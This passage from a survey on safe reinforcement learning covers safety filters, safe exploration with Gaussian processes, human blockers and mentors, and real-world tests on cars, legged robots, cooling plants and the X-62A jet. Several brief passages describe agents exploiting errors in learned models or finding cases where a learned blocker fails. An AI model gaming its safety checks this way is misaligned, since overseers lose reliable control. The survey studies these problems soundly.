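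A filter learned by a neural network can also become too strict. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one for a cart that balances a pole while moving to a target. Without one regularising term in its training, the filter still worked, but it restricted the agent more and task performance fell.

The theorem also assumes that the dynamics and the filter stay the same. The dynamics change if the track becomes wet, and the filter changes if it updates its model during training, as the one Wabersich and Zeilinger tested on a pendulum did. Finally, the theorem assumes that every episode starts in the safe set.

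### A test with a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on two Safety Gymnasium tasks with a simulated two-wheeled car. In *Goal*, the car had to reach a fixed point without hitting any of four pillars or crossing the wall around the area. In *Circle*, it had to drive around a circle as fast as possible without crossing the wall. The filtered agents used the standard algorithm SAC. They were compared with CPO and an unfiltered SAC agent whose episodes ended at the first violation. Each method was trained with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

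The car's observations contained 72 numbers in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many to compute a perfect filter on a grid. Both filters instead relied on a fallback policy and a safety value trained by reinforcement learning. The *value filter* allowed an action if it was safe according to the learned value. The *roll-out filter* simulated the action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the simulated car safely came almost to a standstill.

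Agents with the roll-out filter had no violations on either task with any seed. Those with the value filter had fewer violations than CPO or plain SAC, but still had some because the learned value was sometimes wrong. On Goal, both filtered agents earned about as much reward as plain SAC, while CPO earned much less and caught up only with longer training. On Circle, the agent with the roll-out filter learned fastest and earned the most reward. According to Oh and colleagues, this may be because the task rewards high speed inside a wall, so an unfiltered agent wastes much of its exploration on crashes.

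These violation counts leave out the preparation. The researchers had already trained the fallback policy for 2 million steps in the simulator, 20 times as many as the agents spent on Goal. No filter protected the car during that phase, so the process as a whole did not avoid failure from the beginning. They also tried several thresholds for the value filter and kept the ones that best combined high return with few violations. A filter can serve many tasks as long as the car and the hazards stay the same, so this preparation does not have to be repeated for each task.

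Unlike the value filter, the roll-out filter could rely on the fact that a stopped car is safe when nothing else moves. Its guarantee came from that fact and from a simulator that matched the world the car drove in, not from this training. If the fallback policy had been bad at stopping, the filter would have blocked more actions, but it would not have let the car crash.

### Why agents keep pushing

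The theorem guarantees that a filtered agent can do as well as the best safe policy, but a learning algorithm may still fail to find that policy. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) trace part of the difficulty to what they call *action aliasing*. When the cart is at 7 metres, projection turns proposals of 0.9, 1.5 and 2 m/s² into the same acceleration of 0.85. All three earn the same reward, so the agent gets no information about which is closest to being safe.

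A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the square of the correction. With a weight of 1, the three proposals lose about 0.003, 0.42 and 1.32 points, which steers the agent back towards 0.85. Markgraf and colleagues tested such penalties on four simulated tasks. With the algorithm A2C, the penalties greatly improved the results on a pendulum and a drone. They slightly reduced the return on a navigation task where the best route passes close to obstacles, because a penalty also changes what the agent is trying to maximise.

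Some researchers instead build the projection into the policy network, so that the learning algorithm can calculate how the filter changes each action. Both designs have the same best return in theory, but when Markgraf and colleagues trained this design using TD3 without a penalty, several runs failed to converge. Adding a penalty fixed this, but training took 3 to 12 times as much computing time as with a filter outside the policy.

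### What training with a filter gains

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured the benefits on a simulated Crazyflie, a small four-rotor drone. The drone had to follow a figure-of-eight, but its position limits were 5 per cent tighter than the path, so the task and the safety rule conflicted. The researchers used a predictive filter, penalised the square of each correction, and started every episode from a state where the filter could find a safe plan. The maximum return was 250.

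| | Trained without filter | Trained without filter, violations penalised | Trained with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return when flown with filter | 200.2 | 210.3 | 214.1 |
| Return when flown without filter | 222.1 | 222.2 | 31.2 |
| Training steps that broke a limit | 82.8% | 67.0% | 0.22% |
| Rate of change of the controls | 16.4 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| Time per training step | 2.3 ms | 2.8 ms | 11.6 ms |

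Adding the filter to a policy that had trained without it cut the return by about 10 per cent. Training with the filter recovered nearly two thirds of that loss and more than halved the jerkiness of the controls. But penalising violations recovered almost as much and made the controls even smoother. The remaining 2 per cent difference in return is small compared with the standard deviation of about 14 points.

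The gain in safety during training is much clearer. The filtered agent broke a limit on only 0.22 per cent of steps, and only because the researchers had softened the limits so that the filter always found a solution. Each training step took five times as long, but the agent needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200, which makes the filter worthwhile if training takes place on real hardware.

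An agent can also become dependent on its filter. The filtered agent's return fell from 214.1 to 31.2 when it flew without the filter. With a correction penalty ten times as heavy, its return was 210.7 with or without the filter, but the drone still broke its limits when it flew without it.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then flew a real Crazyflie with policies trained in simulation. With the filter on during flight, the policy trained without it scored 263.5 out of 375, and the policy trained with it scored 316.1. A policy trained with a penalty for violations again came close, at 311.7. The model's largest measured error was 0.127, but the filter allowed for only 0.052 because the researchers treated the biggest errors as outliers. The model was therefore not conformant, so the filter's hard guarantee did not carry over to the real drone.

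Chattering can be much more violent on a robot that has to keep its balance. In *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026) had a humanoid robot reach towards a basketball while a filter kept it away from the ball. When its policy had been trained without the filter, the robot thrashed so hard that operators had to stop it in five of ten trials. The researchers then fine-tuned the policy with the filter running, gave it the location of the nearest constraint, and penalised corrections by the filter. After this fine-tuning, the robot completed all ten trials, and the share of time it spent inside the safety margin fell from 47 to 8 per cent.

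They repeated the test with a second policy, which needed no emergency stops even without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning cut the time it spent in violation from 7.6 to 5.2 per cent but raised its average tracking error from 5.5 to 12.2 centimetres. Some extra error is unavoidable when the planned movement goes through the obstacle, but the researchers suspect the error also rose because this policy had no information about its position in the room.

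The same pattern appears in competitive games. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, simulated two four-legged robots, one trying to cross a line and the other trying to stop it. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Robots trained with one method and no safety filter won 68.1 per cent of their games. Adding a filter after training cut this to 46.0 per cent and made the robots no safer. Robots that had trained with the same filter won 77.5 per cent. However, robots trained with CPO won more often when a filter was added after training.

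Wu and colleagues also extend the theorem to such games. If both players have perfect filters and neither can improve its policy in the filtered game, then neither can gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game. Their filter was learned and imperfect, and even the robots trained with it avoided violations in only 87.9 per cent of games. They leave open what can be proved for such filters.

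*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows that even an imperfect safety filter can reduce task performance only slightly. They trained a simulated humanoid with 29 joints to walk while keeping clear of a protected area. With a learned filter, it kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered return and was safe 99.95 per cent of the time, though without any formal guarantee. When no safe action exists, a case the theorem excludes, the filter chooses the action with the least predicted harm. After a hard push, the robot stopped trying to balance and fell away from the area where a person would be standing.

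## What if no reliable model exists beforehand?

The main objection to analysing safety in advance is that a safety filter is only as good as its model of the danger, and many tasks have no good model. An engineer could in principle avoid every failure by using domain knowledge, but often no precise description of the risk exists. Xu and colleagues accept that safety during training is hard to guarantee without prior knowledge of the system, the constraints and the environment. They also point out that filters that correct individual actions often rely on precise one-step predictions, which limits them to fairly simple dynamics. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, add that a good simulator can be impossible to build for tasks with a lot of physical contact.

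A wrong model can do more harm than none, because people rely on it. Take the filter that lets the cart speed up 10 metres from the wall, which leaves it 7.75 metres away at 5 metres per second. The filter assumes brakes of 2 m/s². If they really deliver 1.5 m/s², the cart needs

$$\frac{5^2}{2 \times 1.5} = 8.33 \text{ metres}.$$

Once the filter has allowed one bad action, the cart hits the wall at about 1.3 metres per second even with full braking from then on, so no later check can prevent the collision.

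A filter built for a worst case of 1.5 blocks the action. At 4 metres per second, it allows full acceleration only from 10.6 metres or more, compared with 8.5 for the other filter. The extra two metres are a small restriction in return for safety, but the engineer has to know that 1.5 is the worst case. If nobody knows the worst case, the only safe assumption may be so low that the filter hardly lets the cart move.

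An agent that starts with no knowledge cannot reliably avoid traps, as the two-button case proves. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to start with a little knowledge and safely gain more. The agent can learn a model while staying inside a small region already known to be safe, or it can ask a person who recognises the danger.

### Growing a safe set

Suppose the cart starts each trial 10 metres from the wall at a chosen speed and brakes fully. The agent must find the highest speed from which the cart can stop before the wall. It is given one safe speed, 2 metres per second, but not the strength of the brakes. After each trial it measures the margin, the distance left between the cart and the wall.

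To draw conclusions about speeds it has not tried, the agent can use a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from noisy measurements. For every speed $v$, it gives a best estimate $\mu(v)$ of the margin and a standard deviation $\sigma(v)$, which is small near speeds the agent has tried and large elsewhere. The agent then assumes that the true margin lies within a band

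$$\mu(v) - \beta\sigma(v) \;\le\; m(v) \;\le\; \mu(v) + \beta\sigma(v),$$

where $\beta$ is large enough for the whole band to be correct with high probability. To be safe, the agent plans with the bottom of the band.

It also needs an assumption about how quickly the margin can change. Let $L$ be the most by which the margin can shrink for each extra metre per second. The agent may then try a new speed $v'$ if, for some speed $v$ already known to be safe,

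$$\mu(v) - \beta\sigma(v) - L\,|v' - v| \ge 0.$$

Suppose the trials at 2 metres per second give an estimated margin of 9 metres, plus or minus 0.2 metres, and $L$ is 4. The pessimistic margin is 8.8 metres, and $8.8/4 = 2.2$, so every speed up to $2 + 2.2 = 4.2$ metres per second is safe. The agent tries 4.2. If the brakes deliver 2 m/s², the margin there is about 5.6 metres, and with the same measurement error the next limit is 5.5. The following limits are 6.1 and 6.2. The steps shrink along with the margin, and the limit stops growing at about 6.26 metres per second, so the cart finds almost the whole safe range, which ends at 6.32, without touching the wall.

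This depends on $L$. Between 1 and 2 metres per second, the margin falls by only 0.75 metres, so an engineer who had seen only slow trials might consider $L = 1$ a cautious choice. With that value, the agent would immediately approve speeds up to 10.8 metres per second, and a cart braking from that speed would hit the wall at nearly 9 metres per second. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so data from the safe region lead to underestimates of the danger outside it. A patch of oil on the track would be worse, because the margin could then change abruptly and no value of $L$ would be correct.

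The same problem arises when a designer relies on the Gaussian process alone. Its *kernel*, the rule for how similar the function's values are at nearby inputs, determines how smooth the function is assumed to be. If the real function is rougher than that, the band will be too narrow in the places the agent has not yet visited.

### From single numbers to whole policies

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced this kind of search in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, with an algorithm called SafeOpt. SafeOpt suits problems where an engineer wants to tune a few settings, such as those of a simple controller, without ever trying a dangerous combination.

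An agent that moves from state to state also has to be able to get back. A rover may find that the bottom of a crater is level but be unable to climb out. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) therefore let the agent enter a new state only if it is confident that the state is safe and has a safe way out. Their agent knows how its actions move it around, but has to use noisy measurements to learn which states are safe. This addresses the part of the objection about missing descriptions of the risk, but the agent still needs some measurement that warns of danger before harm occurs.

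In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017) consider the case where the agent has to learn the dynamics. They use a *Lyapunov function*, a number that falls as the system settles towards a resting point, much as a swinging pendulum loses energy. If the agent can show that this number falls throughout a region around that point, for every outcome plausible under its model, the system will stay in that region. Each new batch of data narrows the range of plausible outcomes, so the agent can certify a larger region as safe.

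Methods like SafeOpt become impractical when the policy has more than a few parameters, according to As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*. They also object that the 2017 method needs a simulator. Their own algorithm, ActSafe, learns a model of the dynamics and uses it to judge whole policies. It starts from at least one policy that meets the cost limit $d$, and keeps a set $\mathcal{M}$ of all the models that still fit the data. The pessimistic cost of a policy $\pi$ is its expected cost under the worst of them:

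$$P(\pi) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}} J_c(\pi, f).$$

A new policy $\pi$ joins the safe set if some policy $\pi'$ already in it satisfies

$$P(\pi') + D(\pi, \pi') \le d,$$

where $D$ limits how much more the new policy could cost, given how differently the two behave. For example, if the limit is 25 and the known policy has a pessimistic cost of 18, the agent can add policies up to a distance of 7. If more data bring the pessimistic cost down to 12, the allowance grows to 13.

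Before pursuing reward, ActSafe runs a number of episodes using the safe policies that visit the states and actions where its model's predictions are most uncertain. An agent that only pursued reward might never gather the data needed to show that a better policy is safe.

ActSafe comes with a proof by As and colleagues that, with high probability, every policy it runs meets the cost limit and it eventually gets close to the best policy it can safely reach. The proof assumes continuous dynamics with a known bound on their complexity, random noise of a known size, and a safe starting policy. The number of episodes the proof requires grows at least with the sixth power of an episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by at least 64. The limit applies to expected cost, so unless the limit is zero, individual episodes can still include failures.

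A Gaussian-process version of ActSafe explored two standard simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, for ten episodes without breaking the safety limits. A version that planned with its best estimate instead of the worst plausible model did break them, although it earned more reward afterwards.

Gaussian processes are too slow for robots that learn from camera images in Safety Gym, so ActSafe used a group of neural networks instead. Every agent also had 200,000 steps of warm-up in which unsafe behaviour was not penalised, because networks with random initial weights cannot predict danger. After that, ActSafe broke the cost limit much less than the methods it was compared with, but did not avoid violations completely. The warm-up was less than 5 per cent of the training data, though on a real robot it might be the most dangerous part.

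### How far can safe exploration go?

Yang and colleagues prove that all these methods need some form of continuity. Suppose an agent has found every action that it can show to be safe with its current model. To approve more, it has to rule out some of the bad outcomes the model still allows outside this feasible zone, but it can collect data only inside the zone. Exploration therefore stops unless that data also gives information about what happens outside.

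Safe equilibrium exploration repeats two steps. It computes the largest feasible zone under the current model, then uses data from that zone to rule out as many of the model's predictions as it can. Suppose an action the agent has tried leads to state 5, and the model still allows a similar action, one unit away, to lead to any whole-numbered state from 3 to 7. If outcomes can differ by at most 1.73 per unit of difference between actions, the new outcome must lie between 3.27 and 6.73, which leaves 4, 5 and 6. A looser bound of 2 would rule out none of the five possibilities.

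Each round can only shrink the set of predictions and enlarge the zone. The process ends at an *equilibrium*, where more data from the zone would not improve the model and the model cannot justify a larger zone. This may happen well before the agent has found everything that is truly safe.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on three small simulated tasks, with no violations. It found the whole feasible zone for a simple moving object, about 96 per cent of it for a vehicle steering around an obstacle, and only 52 per cent for a pendulum. The moving-object results show how sensitive the method is to the assumed bound on change, whose true value was 1.73.

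| Assumed bound | Rounds until exploration stopped | Share of the feasible zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

An estimate 16 per cent too high was enough to end exploration almost immediately. An estimate that is too low is worse, because the agent may rule out the outcome that leads to a crash. Yang and colleagues advise starting with a high estimate and lowering it until exploration gives a reasonable result, without going below the true value. But a designer who doesn't know the true value cannot tell when to stop, and every reduction appears to help until one causes an accident. Yang and colleagues also describe how to estimate the bound from recorded data, but the slow trials of the cart show how such an estimate can be too low.

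The violation-free results also depended partly on the starting models. Yang and colleagues built these around the true dynamics, so the correct outcome was always among the predictions. For the moving object and the pendulum, they also gave the agent the exact dynamics in a small region around the resting point. Without that region, the agent found 0.04 per cent of the feasible zone for the moving object. Yang and colleagues suggest that a real project could build its starting model from plausible ranges for mass and friction, or from earlier data.

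The tasks were small because the method has to go through every combination of state and action. The task with the moving object has 6,355 combinations, and doubling that number can make the model update take eight times as long to compute.

### Failing in imagination

Neural networks can model much larger systems, and an agent can fail inside a learned model without causing harm. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2021) train the agent on short runs simulated in such a model and penalise it heavily for any that end in failure.

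Unlike the designer of an ordinary penalty, they can calculate how large it has to be. Suppose rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ per step, and that once failure has become unavoidable it happens within $H$ steps. In the imagined world, a failed agent receives $-C$ on every step forever. An agent that is doomed can earn at most $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps before that begins, while a safe agent earns at least $r_{\min}$ per step. The safe agent is always better off if

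$$\frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H) - \gamma^H C}{1-\gamma},
\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad
C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}.$$

For example, a cart loses 1 point per half-second step and never exceeds 5 metres per second. If it can no longer stop in time, it will hit the wall within five steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, any penalty $C$ above about 1.05 per step is enough. Such a small penalty works because it continues forever, giving a discounted total of about 105 points. If failure could take 100 steps, $C$ would have to be above 2.73.

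The calculation works only if the imagined runs are accurate, so a wrong model causes the same problem as a wrong simulator. In experiments on simulated robots, Thomas and colleagues reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

Learning in an inaccurate model brings a further danger, which Frauenknecht and colleagues call *model exploitation*. An agent that searches a model for the highest reward tends to find the places where the model's errors make the predicted reward too high. For example, if the model has no data on the last metre of track and happens to predict very strong brakes there, the agent will learn to wait until the last metre to brake.

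### Treating ignorance as danger

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (April 2026) treats a state its model cannot predict as though it were a failure. Its method, Dyna-SAuR, trains seven neural networks to predict the next state. Their predictions agree where the networks have plenty of data and usually differ where they have little. When the predictions differ, the agent counts the model as unreliable.

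The method then repeats three steps:

1. It trains the seven networks on all the data collected so far.
2. It trains a safety filter entirely on imagined runs. The filter earns 1 point for every step that stays both safe and predictable, and loses 100 when a run leaves that region.
3. It trains the agent with the filter in place, partly in the model and partly through 40,000 steps in the environment. These steps supply new data for the networks.

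As the networks improve, the predictable region grows and the filter allows more. The filter still learns from failures, but imagined ones. Many of its practice runs start shortly before the point where an earlier imagined run went wrong, when recovery may still be possible. In a test on a pole-balancing cart, failures became more frequent when the researchers removed this and their other methods of choosing starting states.

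Researchers compared Dyna-SAuR with other methods on two simulated tasks, using ten random seeds for each. In the first, a cart had to travel to a goal while balancing a pole. The second was a two-legged walker with 17 state variables. Dyna-SAuR failed at most once in training on the cart, and on both tasks it had at least 100 times fewer failures than the comparison methods, including PPO-Lagrangian. It earned more reward than the other safe methods on the cart and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian on the walker. A model-based agent that ignored safety earned more than Dyna-SAuR on both.

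These counts start only after the agent has received its initial data, 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker. The cart's data came from a standard balancing controller with added noise. For the walker, the researchers first trained another agent to step forward and keep its balance, then recorded data from a partly trained version with added noise. The totals exclude any falls during that process. On a real two-legged robot, someone would have to find a safe way to collect those 4 million steps.

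Dyna-SAuR offers no rigorous guarantee, as Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge in their June 2026 review. The review also covers UPSi, a method from the same institute that Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues designed to come closer to a proof (*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, 2026). UPSi is a predictive filter of the kind Wabersich and Zeilinger introduced, so it has to find a complete backup plan before it allows an action. Its model is again a group of neural networks.

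For each step of a plan, UPSi computes an ellipsoid meant to contain every state the system could reach. It enlarges the ellipsoid to allow for random noise and for the error it makes by treating curved dynamics as straight lines. The whole ellipsoid has to stay within the safety limits and within the region where the model is reliable. For a single state variable, the test of reliability is

$$\frac{\text{variance due to noise}}{\text{variance due to noise} + \text{variance due to disagreement}} \ge \xi.$$

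If the noise has a variance of 0.04 and the networks' predictions have a variance of 0.01, the ratio is 0.8. If the variance of the predictions rises to 0.12, the ratio falls to 0.25. With a threshold $\xi$ of 0.5, the filter could use the first prediction in a plan but not the second. Noise alone doesn't disqualify a prediction, because the ellipsoid already allows for it.

Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the ellipsoids contain every possible outcome if, wherever the model counts as reliable, its average prediction is correct and it does not underestimate the noise. The proof also requires limits on the size of the noise and on how sharply the dynamics can curve. When they supplied these limits for a cart with a pole, the ellipsoids contained the states reached in 100,000 simulated runs.

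In practice such limits are often unknown. For the learning experiments, the researchers left out the corrections that depend on them and let the filter relax its constraints when it found no solution. They acknowledge that these simplifications break the formal guarantee. Over eight random seeds, UPSi still had substantially fewer failures than an earlier neural-network filter that ignored disagreement. The improvement was larger on a cart with a pole and a drone with 12 state variables than on a pendulum. UPSi earned about as much reward as an unfiltered agent, but it still can't run in real time because solving for a plan at every step is too slow.

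Both methods use disagreement between networks to detect where the model is wrong, which works only if the networks' inputs show that the situation is new. Suppose the cart has collected all its data on a dry track, and its state contains only distance and speed. When it rains, the networks receive the same kinds of numbers as before and all predict a braking deceleration of 2 m/s², so the filter detects no uncertainty and approves the action that ends in a crash.

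### Asking a person

People can often recognise danger they cannot describe in equations. A driving instructor, for example, will reach for the brake without calculating a stopping distance. Human help can therefore make up for both a missing model and a missing definition of what counts as harm.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this on Atari games in *Trial without Error*. A person watched the agent learn for about four hours and blocked any action that would lead to a catastrophe, which the researchers defined separately for each game. A second program, the *blocker*, learned to imitate the person's decisions and then took over the blocking.

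When catastrophes were easy to recognise, the blocker prevented all of them without slowing the agent's learning. An agent that learned from penalties alone kept causing catastrophes because it forgot the danger once it stopped encountering it. When catastrophes were more complex, the blocker reduced their number but did not eliminate them. The agent found situations in which the blocker made mistakes, much as an agent can exploit errors in a learned model.

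Saunders and colleagues concluded that the scheme would need an infeasible amount of human labour in harder environments. The reason is that a person has to watch all the harmless actions while waiting for the dangerous ones. If the blocker needs $N$ examples of dangerous actions, these make up a fraction $\rho$ of all actions, and each takes $t$ seconds to judge, the total time is

$$\frac{N\,t}{\rho}.$$

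Suppose the blocker needs 1,000 examples of dangerous actions and each judgement takes one second. If one action in 100 is dangerous, a person has to watch for about 28 hours. If one in 10,000 is, it takes 116 days without a break. Teaching by supervision takes longer when the danger is rarer, and serious accidents are usually rare.

An agent that asks for help only when it needs it could save most of this time. Plaut, Zhu and Russell studied such an agent in their 2024 paper on avoiding catastrophe. In each round, the agent either acts by itself or asks a mentor what to do, and it can apply what it learns to similar situations. Its score for a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. Its overall score is the product of these probabilities, because it has to survive every round.

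Their first result is that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help at a constant rate forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. If the mentor's behaviour can vary in arbitrarily complicated ways, the agent may never be able to work out from past answers what to do next.

The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn in standard online learning theory, where mistakes are harmless. For this case, Plaut, Zhu and Russell give an algorithm whose rate of questions and regret compared with the mentor both tend towards zero.

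The cart shows why simplicity helps. Suppose it always approaches at 4 metres per second and first sees the wall at a random distance between 5 and 15 metres. The mentor brakes immediately if the wall is closer than 10 metres and otherwise waits. The agent knows that the mentor brakes below some fixed distance, but not what that distance is. If the mentor has braked at 9 metres and waited at 12, the agent knows to brake below 9 and wait above 12. It asks only in between, so it never has to guess. Each answer narrows that range, and on average the agent asks about 18 questions in its first 10,000 trips and only 27 in its first million.

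If the mentor also considered rain, the slope of the track and the weight of the load, the agent would have more to learn and would ask more often. If the rule depended on something the agent could not observe, the answers it had already learned would sometimes be wrong. In a 2025 paper, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended the positive result to Markov decision processes with irreversible actions, again assuming that the agent can learn the mentor's policy and transfer knowledge between similar states.

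Other researchers have used mentors in similar ways. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent hands a decision to an adviser when acting alone might lead into a trap. Kosoy's guarantee covers problems with finitely many states, actions and candidate environments. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent that explores only by letting a mentor act, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, the agent performs roughly as well as the mentor or better.

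All these results require a mentor who avoids the danger, and the agent can still make mistakes even if its rate of mistakes approaches zero. The help also has to arrive in time. A cart moving at 4 metres per second travels 8 metres in the two seconds a person takes to answer, so the agent has to ask at least 8 metres before it needs the answer, unless it slows the cart first.

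## What has been tried on real machines?

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) let a car learn by trial and error on a real road. They relied on a safety driver, who can intervene in time because they are already at the controls. Other teams have used automatic checks on a walking robot, cooling plants, a fighter jet and a robot arm.

### A car with a safety driver

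The car was a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric vehicle weighing about 500 kilograms. The agent used one camera image and the car's speed and steering angle to choose a new steering angle and a target speed. It had no map and no model of the car, and its policy started from random values. Kendall and colleagues rewarded the agent for forward speed and ended an episode when the human driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h. The driver then returned the car to the middle of the lane.

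After 11 training episodes, which took 15 minutes, the better of two versions followed the whole 250-metre private road without help. A policy that only drove straight needed 11 interventions on the same road.

The 11 training episodes covered 195.5 metres in total, so none reached the end of the road. On average, the driver stepped in or the car went too fast every 18 metres. The low speed and the driver limited the harm these failures could do, but the agent still learned from failing.

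Kendall and colleagues concede that this signal gets weaker as the agent improves. A car driving at 10 km/h gets the signal every few seconds if it needs help every 18 metres, but has to drive for almost two hours to get it if it needs help only every 18 kilometres.

### A walking robot with a recovery controller

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a team mostly from Google automated the intervention on a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot weighing 12.7 kilograms. The agent chose how often the robot stepped, how long each foot stayed in the air and, in one task, where the feet landed. A conventional controller used a simplified model of the robot's motion to turn these choices into motor torques.

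A recovery controller, which the team had tuned in simulation, took over from the agent to steady the robot whenever the robot entered a *trigger set* of states close to a fall. These included a body height outside 20 to 30 centimetres, a tilt of more than about 15 degrees, and a sideways speed above 0.5 metres per second. In the full method, the robot predicts its next steps before the agent gets control back. This prediction took too much computing on the real robot, so the recovery controller ran for one second each time instead.

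| Task | Training time on the robot | Falls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk efficiently | 45 minutes | 0 | 34% less energy than the standard trot |
| Walk with feet close together | 29 minutes | 0 | Feet 41% closer together |
| Balance on two legs | 28 minutes | 4 | Up to four hops in a row |

The count of four falls comes from *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022). The agent had already practised that task in simulation, yet the recovery controller's share of the steps dropped only from 82.5 to 67.5 per cent during training. In the efficient-walking task, its share dropped from 20 per cent to almost nothing.

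Longer training would probably have produced falls in the other tasks too. In simulation, a robot using the same method fell about 335 times in 13,600 practice runs of the narrow walk. That robot was a heavier model with a learned recovery policy, so its fall rate may not apply to the A1, but its falls show that the method does not rule them out.

The experiment also compared a trigger set hand-designed from engineers' knowledge with a learned safety critic. In the first round of training on the narrow walk, neither led to a fall. The trigger set handed over control on 6.8 per cent of steps. The critic did so on 75.6 per cent, which left the agent little chance to learn.

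### Cooling plants with written limits

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that directly controls the cooling of several Google data centres. Every five minutes, it reads thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of possible actions and picks the most efficient one that meets the operators' limits. The local control system then checks the instruction against its own limits before carrying it out. Control passes to the plant's ordinary rules if the AI system breaks a limit, and operators can switch the AI system off at any time.

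Energy savings grew from 12 to about 30 per cent in nine months. Gamble and Gao call the operation safe and dependable but do not report the number of violations. It is also unclear whether the system used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as an example without a public primary source showing that the controller was learned that way.

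A later project has better documentation. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, worked at DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment firm Trane, and they describe their algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. Their agent controlled the chillers, pumps and cooling towers of a university campus and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic. It had 12 settings to choose and had to respect two kinds of limit:

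- 59 limits applied to the settings themselves, such as the lowest water temperature the agent could request. The agent could always meet these, because it could check a setting before sending it.
- 24 limits applied to later sensor readings. To meet these, the agent had to predict what the plant would do, which it learned from data.

For the second kind, ten neural networks predicted each reading, and the agent added the standard deviation of their predictions to the predicted value as a safety margin. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F, and the networks predict a peak of 44.6°F with a standard deviation of 0.6°F. The total is 45.2°F, so the agent discards the action.

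The trials lasted three months at each site, and the agent alternated with Trane's existing controller, usually a day at a time. The agent used 9 per cent less energy on the campus and 13 per cent less in the mixed building. It broke limits on sensor readings about as often as the existing controller did. If a violation went beyond a set tolerance, or if no permitted action remained, the existing controller took over until an operator switched the agent back on.

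These violations were acceptable because the managers had allowed for small ones.

### A fighter jet with flight limits

In aviation, putting a trusted safeguard around an untrusted controller is called *run-time assurance*. A simple monitor tracks the aircraft, and a proven backup takes over when the aircraft nears a limit. The F-16's automatic collision-avoidance system works on this principle, though it guards against the pilot's mistakes, steering away from the ground or another aircraft if the pilot fails to. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* credits the system with saving a number of lives.

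The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test new flight controls. In December 2022, the Air Force and the research agency DARPA began flying it with agents that had learned air combat on their own in billions of simulated runs. Early versions of the agents beat human pilots in simulation but had no rules against overloading the airframe. Engineers added such rules before the real flights.

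According to The Air Current, the aircraft also had a system of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but rated every test as no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight, because the safety trips did not depend on the agents.

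In September 2023, the jet flew mock dogfights against a piloted F-16 and came within 2,000 feet of it. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, counts 21 test flights in the programme and reports that the pilots never used their safety switch during the dogfights. According to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, DARPA also says that the agents broke no training rules, but officials would not reveal who won.

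None of these statements gives the number of automatic safety trips. A trip disconnects the agent without any action by the pilot, so even if the pilot never used the switch, the agents may not have stayed within the limits on their own.

Testing has continued with new agents and tasks. In April 2026, an agent used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* reports 27 such intercepts over eight flights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a second programme that month, which put another supplier's agent on the jet and tested stricter rules to keep it within user-set limits. Lockheed Martin has tested an agent that evades missiles, again with pilots aboard who could disengage it, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion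 AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). These accounts describe the agents' achievements but give no failure counts.

### A robot arm beside a person

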